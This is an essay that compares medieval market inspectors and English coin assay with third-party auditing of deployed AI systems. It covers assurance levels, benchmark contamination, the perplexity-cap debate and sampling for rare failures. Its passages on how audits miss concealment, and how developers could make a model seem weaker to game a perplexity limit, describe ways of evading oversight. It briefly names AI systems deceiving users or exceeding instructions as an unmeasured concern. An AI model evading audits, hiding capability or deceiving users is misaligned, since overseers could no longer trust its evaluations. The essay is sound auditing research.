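# What historical market inspection regimes teach about auditing deployed AI systems

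## Market inspectors and AI auditors

In market inspection, someone other than the buyer or seller checks the goods on sale. Ancient Greek cities had a market officer called the agoranomos, Rome had aediles, and in the Middle Ages officials and trade associations from Baghdad to London weighed bread, tested silver and searched workshops for bad work. AI auditing is recent but has a similar purpose. Outside organisations test AI systems, sometimes examine the companies behind them, and report whether they meet a standard or match the company's claims.

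This section compares AI auditing with three historical inspection regimes. In medieval Islamic cities, the muhtasib inspected the markets. In England, assayers tested coins and plate (gold and silver wares) for their precious-metal content. Guilds were associations of tradesmen whose officers inspected the work of their own trade.

### The muhtasib

Muslim writers use the word hisba for every Muslim's duty to order good and forbid evil. They also use it more narrowly for the public office built on that duty, in which an appointed official, the muhtasib, supervised markets and public morals. A twelfth-century Syrian manual for the muhtasib is available in English as al-Shayzari's *The Book of the Islamic Market Inspector* (1999). Its translator, R. P. Buckley, opens it with a history of the post.

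The office of market inspector began in a simpler form. Muhammad reportedly put Sa'id b. Sa'id in charge of the market at Medina some time after 629, and Muslim biographers credit both Muhammad and the caliph 'Umar with appointing women to the same market. The usual title was 'amil al-suq, "market officer". No account of the duties survives from the period, so Buckley reconstructs them from a ninth-century treatise by Yahya b. 'Umar on the Islamic west, where the older form of the office continued. The officer dealt mostly with weights, measures and scales, and had few religious duties.

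The Abbasid caliphs, who took power in 750, gave the post its religious title, muhtasib. According to Buckley, the first known muhtasibs were 'Asim al-Ahwal, who died around 759, and Yahya b. Zakariya, whom the caliph appointed in Baghdad in 774. Hamdani (2008), in *The Muhtasib as Guardian of Public Morality in the Medieval Islamic City*, dates the change of title about a century later. The earlier date may come from chroniclers applying the title retroactively. At least one gave it to a man in pre-Islamic Mecca, which Buckley calls an anachronism.

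Scholars also dispute the office's origin. Many trace it to the agoranomos of the Byzantine cities, while Buckley sees no need for a foreign model. Ghabin (2008), in *Some Jāhilī Origins of the Ḥisba*, points to pre-Islamic Arabia, where people at the fair of 'Ukaz raised a "flag of betrayal" against a man who had broken faith and urged everyone to shun him.

The muhtasib could look for offences on his own initiative and impose discretionary punishments, which Islamic law calls ta'zir. Judges handled crimes with fixed penalties. Al-Shayzari tells the muhtasib to warn first offenders, punish repeated offences in proportion, and hang a whip and a tall conical cap from his booth as a deterrent. He also forbids him to set prices, but tells him to force hoarders of food to sell.

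The muhtasib could not do all this alone, so he relied on helpers who patrolled the streets and scouts who reported to him. For a trade he did not understand, he could appoint an 'arif, a respected member of that trade, to watch it for him. The 'arif might have his own shop to favour. In Egypt the title became grander over time. The Fatimid caliphs, who ruled there until the twelfth century, gave new muhtasibs robes of honour and processions, and under the Mamluks (1250–1517) only three muhtasibs covered the whole country. Buckley concludes that before and during al-Shayzari's lifetime the post was probably little more than a sinecure, and that traders mostly dealt with assistants. That would fit how rarely the muhtasib appears in the Geniza papers, a large store of everyday documents from medieval Egypt.

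### Al-Shayzari's manual

Al-Shayzari wrote *The Book of the Islamic Market Inspector* around the middle of the twelfth century, according to a review by the historian Pedro Chalmeta (2004). It is the oldest surviving practical handbook for market inspectors from the eastern Islamic lands. Its forty chapters cover the inspector's own conduct, the layout of markets and the units of weight, and then individual trades, such as bakers, butchers, sausage makers, apothecaries, money changers, goldsmiths, physicians and schoolteachers. Al-Shayzari describes the common frauds in these trades so that the inspector can catch them.

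Two later Egyptian writers, Ibn al-Ukhuwwa (died 1338) and Ibn Bassam, copied much of the book, often word for word and in the same chapter order, and added newer material. Chalmeta suspects that al-Shayzari had reworked a lost ninth-century text from Baghdad. So when all three manuals describe the same trick or test, they may count as only one source.

A manual of this kind is evidence of what an inspector was supposed to do. Al-Shayzari says he wrote his because someone who held the office asked for a short guide, and there is no good reason to think he ever held it himself. Buckley found that most of the duties in the manuals are not confirmed by the chronicles, which mention the muhtasib's daily work mainly when something unusual happened. He still thinks that constant warnings against a practice show that it existed and that somebody at least sometimes acted on them. The copying between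 manuals weakens that argument, since an author could repeat a warning long after the trick had died out. Chalmeta is more confident and considers al-Shayzari's book a fairly exact picture of fraud in Syrian and Egyptian markets. Practice sometimes departed from the rules. The manuals forbid price-setting, yet in 1024 an Egyptian muhtasib fixed the price of bread, the millers and bakers locked their doors, and he lost his post the same day. In *The Muhtasib, Law, and Society in Early Mamluk Cairo and Fustat*, Stilt studies how muhtasibs applied the law on their rounds. The manuals are good evidence of which frauds and tests people knew about, but not of how often anyone ran the tests.

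### Assay and guild search in England

England tested coin and plate separately, but goldsmiths helped test both. At the Trial of the Pyx, a jury publicly tested sample coins from the Royal Mint. The jury at the first recorded public trial, in 1248, had twelve citizens of London and twelve goldsmiths, according to *Our History* by the Goldsmiths' Company, London's goldsmiths' guild. Juries stayed mixed until 1580, when Elizabeth I gave the whole task to the Company.

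The guild policed its own members' plate from the start. A statute of 1300 fixed a standard for gold and silver and required the "guardians of the craft" to test wares and stamp them with a leopard's head. In 1478 another statute made the guild answerable for wares below standard. Its governing officers, the wardens, responded by opening an assay office at Goldsmiths' Hall under a full-time Common Assayer, and makers then had to bring their work there for a "hallmark". The goldsmiths, who judged the Crown's coin as outsiders, therefore judged plate as the governing body of its makers.

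Other trades had guilds too. In *The Economics of Guilds*, Ogilvie (2014) counts 72 livery companies (the London name for guilds) and 14 other occupational associations in the city in 1500. A guild's main legal privilege was its members' exclusive right to practise a trade in a given area, and in most European towns a craftsman needed the guild's licence to work. Royal charters also gave the London guilds power over apprenticeship, prices, wages and the quality of production (AIM25 archive catalogue).

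The wardens enforced quality through the right of search, which let them enter the workshops and shops of their trade and examine materials and finished work. A charter of 1462 confirmed this right to the Goldsmiths in London and elsewhere. According to the University of Cambridge's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*, guild inspection was pass-or-fail, and nobody could legally sell wares that failed.

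According to Ogilvie, by 1600 even the powerful London companies were struggling to control producers in the suburbs or to regulate their own members systematically. Kilburn-Toppin is among the historians who think the companies' decline has been exaggerated. *Crafting Artisanal Identities in Early Modern London* (Kilburn-Toppin, 2013) describes liverymen still working to uphold their authority to inspect.

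### What the buyer cannot see

All three regimes address a problem that economists call information asymmetry. A silversmith knows how much copper went into a cup, but the customer cannot tell by looking. Testing is expensive and sometimes destroys the goods. A fire assay consumes the metal it tests, so the assayer takes a small sample to represent the rest. Honest sellers also suffer, because when buyers cannot tell good silver from bad, a maker who skimps can charge slightly less and take their customers.

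An inspector may know little more than the buyer. Al-Shayzari thought the frauds of apothecaries were the most harmful of all and too numerous for any muhtasib (market inspector) to know, so he advised frightening the apothecaries.

The regimes may not have existed to solve this problem. *Guilds and the Economy*, a page from Oxford's history faculty, presents guild certification as one possible solution, but Ogilvie argues that guilds mainly protected and enriched their members, with some incidental benefit to the public. The evidence in *Information asymmetries and craft guilds in pre-modern markets*, drawn from a large database of quality disputes in early modern Italy, tends to support her view. A high-quality urban textile industry there policed itself well through private dealings and fair sanctions, while guild quality rules generally did harm because entrenched groups could use them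 for their own gain.

The customer of an AI company is in a similar position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many details relevant to safety are confidential and take an expert to interpret. Brundage and colleagues also expect the skimping problem to recur, because a careful developer pays for safety work while a careless one can make much the same claims for less. Nobody can test every possible request. Although testing does not use up an AI system as a fire assay uses up a silver sample, test questions become less reliable once a developer has seen them and can prepare the system for them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in secure environments where the company cannot watch the tests, partly for this reason.

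### What counts as an audit of a deployed system

People use the word "audit" loosely in AI. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model to how AI systems fit together, and found that nearly two-thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. They contrast this with aerospace, where certification requires independent auditors and a traceable process that follows a standard. Certification also requires evidence from the same level as the fault, so a fault of the whole system requires a test of the whole system.

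Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or an organisation. An audit is a systematic examination that uses one or both to assure others that claims are accurate or standards are met. In a third-party audit, the auditor neither built nor operates the system. They propose a narrower kind of third-party audit, which would apply to companies whose AI is at most a year behind the best, rely on non-public information, and examine the company as a whole.

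An audit can examine a model or a deployed AI system. A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A deployed AI system is the model plus its standing instructions, filters, tools and settings, as users encounter it. The EU's AI Act similarly distinguishes a general-purpose model from the system that results when someone builds it into a product. The distinction matters because the same model can behave differently after a small change around it, such as a looser filter or a new tool. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and warn that auditors who examine a test set-up may learn little about the one customers use. Most checking still covers only the model. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

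The regimes also differed in timing, with London plate going to the Hall before sale and the muhtasib's men inspecting goods already on the stall. AI developers mostly check their models before release, by running them against fixed sets of questions. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential behaviours appear only in use, as the data change, users adapt to the system and people find unplanned uses for it. Auditing at that stage is harder in some respects, because the right answer may be unknown or slow to arrive and the company has to correct faults while customers are using the product.

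Audits also differ in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access lets the auditor examine the system's internals, including the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the company's training records. Grey-box access lies between the two. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, outside researchers and users usually have black-box access, trusted third-party auditors grey-box, regulators grey-box or white-box, and a company's own staff white-box. A guild warden, who had the right of search, was closer to the position of a company's own staff than a shopper was.

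### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same verdict on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much an auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust. The last column gives their own estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Feasible when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
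| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal safety documents, wider staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
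| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Collusion; compromised monitoring or hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

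Even at the lowest level, AAL-1, an auditor has more access than a customer and can switch some safety filters on and off and read the model's intermediate reasoning. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, all with very high uncertainty. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have a stake in the demand for them, though they also call for an outside body to audit the auditors.

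For a system already in use, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for what it is running. AAL-2 is the first level that requires them to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers receive, by comparing the models' statistical signatures.

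## The standard an inspector measures against

An inspector needs a standard to test goods against. In a medieval market, this was usually a set of weights, which differed from town to town.

### Local weights

Al-Shayzari devotes a chapter to the units a muhtasib had to know. The most common weight was the ratl, which had twelve waqiyyas. He gives the size of each in dirhams, a small unit of weight that shared its name with a coin.

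| Place | Ratl, in dirhams | Waqiyya, in dirhams |
|---|---|---|
| Homs | 864 | 72 |
| Aleppo | 724 | 60⅓ |
| Shayzar | 684 | 57 |
| Hama | 660 | 55 |
| Damascus | 600 | 50 |
| Egypt | 144 | 12 |

Suppose a customer in Aleppo pays the local price for a ratl of meat, and the butcher weighs it with a ratl from Damascus. The customer gets 600 dirhams of meat instead of 724, or 17% too little, and the butcher can truthfully say that he sold a ratl. A trader in Shayzar who used the ratl of nearby Hama would short his customers by only 3.5%, which few would notice.

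Al-Shayzari wants the muhtasib to know the list so he can understand price differences. He also tells him to be suspicious of a shop that keeps several different ratls without good reason. Sellers should not use weights of a third of a ratl, because a busy man might mistake them for halves. *The Role of Al-Hisba in Monitoring Weights and Measures*, by Hamidia and Sahiri (2026), quotes the popular saying "Every country has its own pound."

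The caliph 'Umar b. 'Abd al-'Aziz, who reigned from 717 to 720, declared that weights and measures should be the same throughout the land. More than four centuries later, the Syrian towns still used their own units, and al-Shayzari warns that his list of them will go out of date because the units change whenever a new sultan takes power.

Seeds offered a rough natural standard. The habba was a barley grain, and the qirat took its name from the carob seed. Al-Shayzari recommends checking a measure of capacity by filling it with small seeds such as mustard or coriander, which are nearly all the same size. But inspectors could not tell from seeds which town's ratl applied, so they needed an official specimen that traders could not alter.

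### The Dar al-'Iyar

Under the Fatimids and later dynasties, Egypt kept its specimens in the Dar al-'Iyar, roughly "house of standards". The historian al-Maqrizi (died 1442) describes how it worked, in a passage that Buckley translates in his notes to al-Shayzari.

The government treasury paid for the building, the workers and their materials. The workers made scales, weights and measures, and the muhtasib or his deputies compared them with the specimens. He endorsed the accurate ones and sent the rest back to be remade. Merchants could buy their equipment only there. Every so often the muhtasib also summoned them to bring in the scales and weights they were using. Officials destroyed any deficient piece and made the owner buy an approved replacement, after which they forgave him. Al-Maqrizi also mentions a milder rule that only required the owner to pay for a repair.

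The recall was probably the most useful part, because a weight that was accurate when sold could later chip or wear down, or its owner could file it down. A merchant with a bad weight also had less reason to hide it, since he lost little more than the price of a new one.

Al-Maqrizi wrote more than two centuries after the Fatimids fell. He describes a routine but doesn't say how many merchants came or how many weights failed. He reports that Saladin kept the house going when he took over the government.

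Accounts of particular cases are rare. Buckley found two from the Abbasid period, possibly about the same incident, in the reign of al-Mu'tadid (892–902). In one, a cotton merchant complained to the caliph about a seller's faulty weights, and the caliph rebuked the muhtasib. In the other, the muhtasib told the seller to make his scales match those of the other merchants. Matching other merchants' scales is a weaker standard than matching an official specimen, since all the scales in a market can become inaccurate in the same way.

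### Silver and coin

The English standard for plate was a proportion, because an inspector cannot tell from a cup's weight how much of it is silver. According to Assay Office London, the statute of 1300 required silver wares to be of sterling standard, 92.5% pure, and gold to be at least 19.2 carats (parts in 24), or 80% pure.

For coin, assayers also had a physical reference called a trial plate, a piece of metal of known fineness. They tested it alongside the coins so that an error in the method would affect both. The Royal Mint Museum has a silver one from 1279 that may be the oldest known. The law allowed the Mint a small deviation, called the remedy, from the standard.

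Parliament sometimes changed the standard for reasons that had little to do with protecting buyers. In the 1690s silversmiths were melting down large quantities of coin to make plate. To discourage this, Parliament raised the standard for plate to 95.84% silver in 1697, while coin stayed at 92.5%. A silversmith who melted 100 ounces of coin had to add about 80 ounces of pure silver to reach the new standard, or refine the metal. A statute of 1719, in force from June 1720, restored the sterling standard of 92.5% and kept 95.84% as an option, known as the "Britannia standard".

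The required purity of gold also changed, falling to 18 carats in the 1470s and rising to 22 under Elizabeth I. In 1854 Parliament allowed gold as low as 9 carats, or 37.5% pure. Assayers could keep testing the same way throughout, because only the pass mark had changed.

### Recipes

Cooked food was harder to standardize. Harisa was a thick pottage of wheat and meat pounded together. Al-Shayzari gives the usual recipe as one sa' of wheat to eight waqiyyas of mutton and one ratl of beef, "without dictating to its makers". The sa' was a measure of volume that varied in size, and the weight of the meat depended on the local ratl. By his own figures, the recipe calls for 1,140 dirhams of meat in Shayzar and 240 in Egypt. Unless the Egyptian sa' was proportionally smaller, a cook there could follow the recipe with about a fifth as much meat for the same amount of wheat.

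Nobody could work out the proportions from a finished bowl, so al-Shayzari wants the 'arif, the muhtasib's watcher within the trade, to be there when the meat goes into the pot and again when the makers finish the dish in the morning. Sausage makers likewise had to add their onions and spices in front of the 'arif so that he knew the quantities. Confectionery came in so many varieties that al-Shayzari gives no general rule and leaves the proportions to the 'arif's knowledge.

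The muhtasib, or market inspector, was to use weight to check whether roast lamb was cooked. He was to weigh each carcass before it went into the oven, write the weight in his register and weigh it again afterwards. If the carcass had not lost a third of its weight, it went back into the oven.

### What an AI auditor can measure against

Some properties of a deployed AI system are easy to measure. An auditor can time its responses or count how often it is unavailable, and compare the results with the contract. An auditor who holds a reference copy of the approved model can also check whether customers are getting that model, much as the muhtasib compared a merchant's ratl with the specimen.

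Other properties have an agreed measure but no pass mark. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use an automated hiring tool to obtain a bias audit, which compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law sets no limit on the difference between groups.

No generally accepted standard exists for much of what worries people most, such as whether a system deceives its users, helps with dangerous requests or goes beyond its instructions. The auditor often has only the developer's own policy to measure against, so a system can pass because the developer promised little.

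Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, list the lack of concrete standards among the main weaknesses of existing evaluation methods. In their alternative, assessors check how the work is done, like an 'arif posted by the pot. They interview everyone from managers to affected members of the public, and score the work against a table of good practice for each stage, from the first idea to monitoring after release. They also examine the data, the models and the test results. Kim and colleagues tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. The method found problems specific to each system. But Kim and colleagues assume that good process leads to better systems, and say that proving it would take long studies across many fields.

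The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and leaves the technical detail to standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission has published a reference to a finished standard, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. The two bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to reach public comment, that October, dealt with quality management, which concerns how a company runs its processes more than how accurate its systems are.

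The Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, for developers to use until standards exist. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models write their own safety frameworks and decide how much risk is acceptable.

### A benchmark that wore out

Benchmarks are the nearest thing AI has to official weights. Each is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking them. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of programming ability, has 500 problems taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. A model receives the report and the code and writes a fix, which a program then checks with tests the model has not seen. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 older problems and discarding the bad ones.

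In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first being faulty tests. Engineers re-examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the bug report never mentioned, such as a function called "get_annotation", a name the model had no way of knowing. Other tests checked for repairs that nobody had asked for.

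The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model had already struggled with, but that is still about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The best score when OpenAI wrote was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

The second reason was that the problems and their solutions were public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI tested models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. A higher score could therefore reflect memorization rather than greater programming skill.

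Passing the tests may not mean the work is good, either. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR paid four maintainers of three of the projects to review fixes that had passed. The maintainers would have rejected many of these PRs (pull requests, or proposed changes to a program).

MMLU, an older benchmark of general knowledge, followed a similar pattern. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to about 90% in 2025, and companies then stopped reporting their scores. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score well above 93% would be suspicious.

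Silver standards, by contrast, stayed useful even though every goldsmith in London knew that the pass mark was 92.5%, because knowing it did not help him pass without putting in the silver. An assay directly measures the property that the buyer cares about, whereas a benchmark uses a few hundred examples to represent everything else, so it stops being useful once a model has seen the answers. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, along with another public benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found less contamination.

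### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that does not depend on a list of exam questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

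loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea eight days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

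The proposal therefore has a unit of measurement but no Dar al-'Iyar. Perplexity also has a version of the ratl problem, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If the first divides the passage into 500 tokens, its average loss is 2 and its perplexity about 7.4. If the second uses 400 tokens, its average loss is 2.5 and its perplexity about 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, provided everyone used the same text. Pachocki himself lists comparison between companies as a difficulty. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily provide a shared text.

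Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, so it does not reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

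Models can improve substantially while their loss stays the same. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among freely downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over neatly, especially once a cap had left companies with no other way to improve. Halving the speed would still be a large effect, so the finding is a better argument against relying on perplexity alone than against using it at all.

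Developers could also game a perplexity limit by making a model seem worse than it is, whereas a merchant wants his goods to seem better. In a crude example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one, yet the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but subtler ones probably exist, and it may not always be clear whether an odd training method is a trick. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, as a first version that others could improve. To enforce it, they would have auditors read the training data and algorithms, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability comes back.

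## Spot checks and sampling

Inspectors who cannot test everything have to choose what to test and when. A seller who can guess their choice only needs to be honest when he expects a test.

### How often the muhtasib should look

Al-Shayzari recommends different timing for different trades. The muhtasib should check traders' smallest weights without warning, because some traders used doctored ones. He should inspect apothecaries' drugs every week. When he is away, the 'arif should check the fish fryers' pans every hour, in case they have mixed fat from the fishes' stomachs into the oil. Sausage makers should work near the muhtasib's booth so he can watch them especially closely, since their frauds are so many that he could hardly know them all.

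This timing mostly fits the frauds it is meant to catch. A trader can swap a false weight for a good one in seconds, so inspectors who announced their visit would find nothing. Frying oil can go bad within a day. Drugs keep longer, so weekly inspection makes more sense for them, but traders can easily prepare for it if it always falls on the same day.

An inspector also has to know what there is to inspect. Al-Shayzari tells the muhtasib to keep a register of the bakers' names and the locations of their shops. Statisticians call such a list a sampling frame, and an inspector who draws from it will never test anything it leaves out. Some sellers of roast meat took advantage of this by slaughtering a lot of lambs, taking only some to the muhtasib and hiding the rest.

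Hourly checks would have needed many people. Ibrahim b. Batha (864–943) was muhtasib for both sides of the river at Baghdad, each with its own large market. The schedule in the manual is a recommendation, and it seems doubtful that anyone looked into every pan every hour.

### Drawing the coins

The Trial of the Pyx had a more formal way of choosing what to test. The English had to sample their coins because the assay destroyed the ones it tested and because, as Stigler (1996) notes in *Statistics and the Question of Standards*, there were too many to weigh one by one.

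An ordinance of 1279 required the Master of the Mint to set aside one coin for every ten pounds of silver he minted, or roughly one penny in 2,400. The coins went into a box with two keys. The Master held one and the warden, another Mint officer, held the other, so neither could open it alone. The King's Assayer was to bring the box to the Exchequer, the royal treasury, four times a year for testing.

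Stigler quotes a description from 1280 of how officials drew the sample. The Master and an official called the Changer turned over a heap of coins on a table and mixed them thoroughly by hand. The Changer then took a handful from the middle, "moving round nine or ten times in one direction or the other", until he had six pounds of coins, or about 1,440 pennies. The earliest documents don't describe how officials chose the sample. Stigler argues that the parties distrusted one another so much that they would only have accepted a choice that looked random to all of them.

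When coins are drawn at random, the Master cannot know which ones the jury will test, so he has to make them all well. Later officials took at least two coins at random from every batch, one for the Mint's own assay and one for the public trial. The modern Mint sets aside one in 5,000 of its two-metal coins and one in 150 of the silver Maundy coins that the monarch gives away at Easter. It passed its latest trial on May 7, 2026, according to The E-Sylum's *The 2026 Verdict of the Pyx* (2026).

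The jury weighed the sample in bulk, perhaps 100 coins at a time. This saved work and was more accurate, because weighing 100 coins at once introduces one weighing error instead of 100. However, a bulk weight can hide uneven coins, since heavy ones make up for light ones. Modern juries therefore weigh some coins individually as well, as the Royal Mint Museum's *Trial of the Pyx* describes. In a 1970s verdict published in The Gazette, the British state's official newspaper, the jury found a bulk quantity of gold coins 4.79 grams too heavy, which was within the permitted variation. It then took out six sovereigns and tested each one.

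### The remedy and the square root

The Mint's permitted deviation, called the remedy, applied in both directions. Anyone paid in light coins was cheated, while heavy coins were worth picking out and melting down. The Newton Project's *Observations concerning the Tryall of the moneys in the Pix*, a note among Isaac Newton's papers, gives the remedy under Queen Anne (1702–14) as two pennyweight for silver (about 0.8% of a pound) and a sixth of a carat for gold (about 0.7%).

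According to Stigler, the early officials set an allowance for a single coin and mistakenly multiplied it by the number of coins in the batch, n, instead of by the square root of n.

Suppose the weights of an honest mint's coins have a standard deviation of s, so about two-thirds of the coins are within s of the average. The remedy, or permitted error, lets a coin be 2s too light, so an honest coin fails about 2% of the time. Multiplying this allowance by 100 lets 100 coins together be 200s too light. But in an honest batch, the heavy coins largely cancel out the light ones. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only √100 × s, or 10s, so an allowance with the same 2% failure rate would have been 20s.

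A dishonest Master could exploit the difference by shaving 1.8s from every coin. On average, 100 coins would then be 180s too light, 20s inside the limit. That margin is two standard deviations of the batch's total weight, so the batch would pass about 98% of the time, as often as a single honest coin. If the allowance were 20s instead of 200s, the batch would practically never pass.

Larger samples should make cheating harder, but under this rule they made it safer:

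| Coins weighed together | Allowance by multiplication | Allowance by square root | Shaving per coin that still passes 98% of the time, by multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2s | 2s | none |
| 25 | 50s | 10s | 1.6s |
| 100 | 200s | 20s | 1.8s |
| 10,000 | 20,000s | 200s | 1.98s |

The 1848 figures in HistData's *Trial of the Pyx*, part of a collection of historical data sets, show how much difference this makes with real coins. The remedy was 12 grains per pound of 5,760 grains, or 0.256 grains per gold sovereign. A pound contained about 47 sovereigns, so if 0.256 grains was a fair allowance for one coin, the square-root rule would allow only about 1.75 grains for the pound instead of 12.

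The mathematician Abraham de Moivre worked out the square-root rule in the 1730s, centuries after the trials began. Stigler thinks Masters of the Mint gradually learned how light they could safely make their coins, but he calls the evidence limited. The English testified that the French did this, and he suspects the French thought the same of the English.

By Newton's time, officials also recorded the shortfall when coins were too light but within the remedy, and the Master had to account to the queen for it. If the coins were too good, officials credited the surplus to him against a later shortfall. A Master who deliberately made his coins light could therefore pass the trial and still owe the Crown the difference. The note describes the procedure but doesn't prove that officials always collected the money.

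### Tolerances for AI scores

An AI auditor can make the same mistake with test scores. Suppose the approved model would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run, but the company serves customers one that would answer 79%. On a test of 400 questions, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which would hide the difference. On 10,000 questions, the standard deviation is 0.4 points. An auditor who flags any score below 79.2% would then catch the weaker model about 69% of the time and wrongly flag the approved model about 2% of the time.

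Suppose the auditor uses a tolerance of 4 points, which is two standard deviations on the 400-question test, and keeps it for the longer test. A company whose model is 3 points worse would then be more likely to pass the longer test, at about 99% of the time compared with about 68% on the shorter one.

An auditor with a reference copy of the approved model can do better by giving both models the same questions. Suppose that, of the 10,000 questions, only the approved model gets 300 right and only the served model gets another 200 right. If the models were equally good, each would be expected to get about 250 of those 500 right, with a standard deviation of about 11. The approved model's 300 is more than four standard deviations above that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, even though the models' overall scores differ by only one percentage point.

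### Finding a rare failure

Some faults are rare but serious, so an average score says little about them. If a fault occurs with frequency p, the chance that n independent random samples include at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of items have a fault, n random samples will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, an inspector needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If one in 20 of a baker's loaves is short, the inspector has to weigh about 60 loaves.

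If an AI failure happens once in 10,000 conversations, an auditor must sample about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. A sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance. Yet a service with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. If reviewers recognise only half the failures they read, they need about 60,000 conversations to have the same 95% chance of finding one.

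The usual alarms on a computer service will not find many of these cases. They monitor error rates, response times and availability, which can all look normal while the answers are wrong. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) found that 53% of verifiable public incidents were silent in this way. Publicly known incidents are not a random sample of failures, so the share among all failures could be quite different.

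Researchers have begun looking for ways to estimate the rate of rare failures from fewer samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry, where researchers simulate molecules and wait for unusual events. One approach steers the sampling towards rare results, then corrects for the steering to estimate how often those results would normally occur.

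Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a related method that samples only from the original model. They start many answers, pause at intervals to see which unfinished ones seem most likely to end in the failure, and sample more continuations of those. In weighted-ensemble methods generally, copies of an unfinished answer split its probability, so ten equal copies count for a tenth each and the extra sampling does not inflate the estimate. In their experiments on safety-related tasks, the method was more efficient and reliable than plain random sampling.

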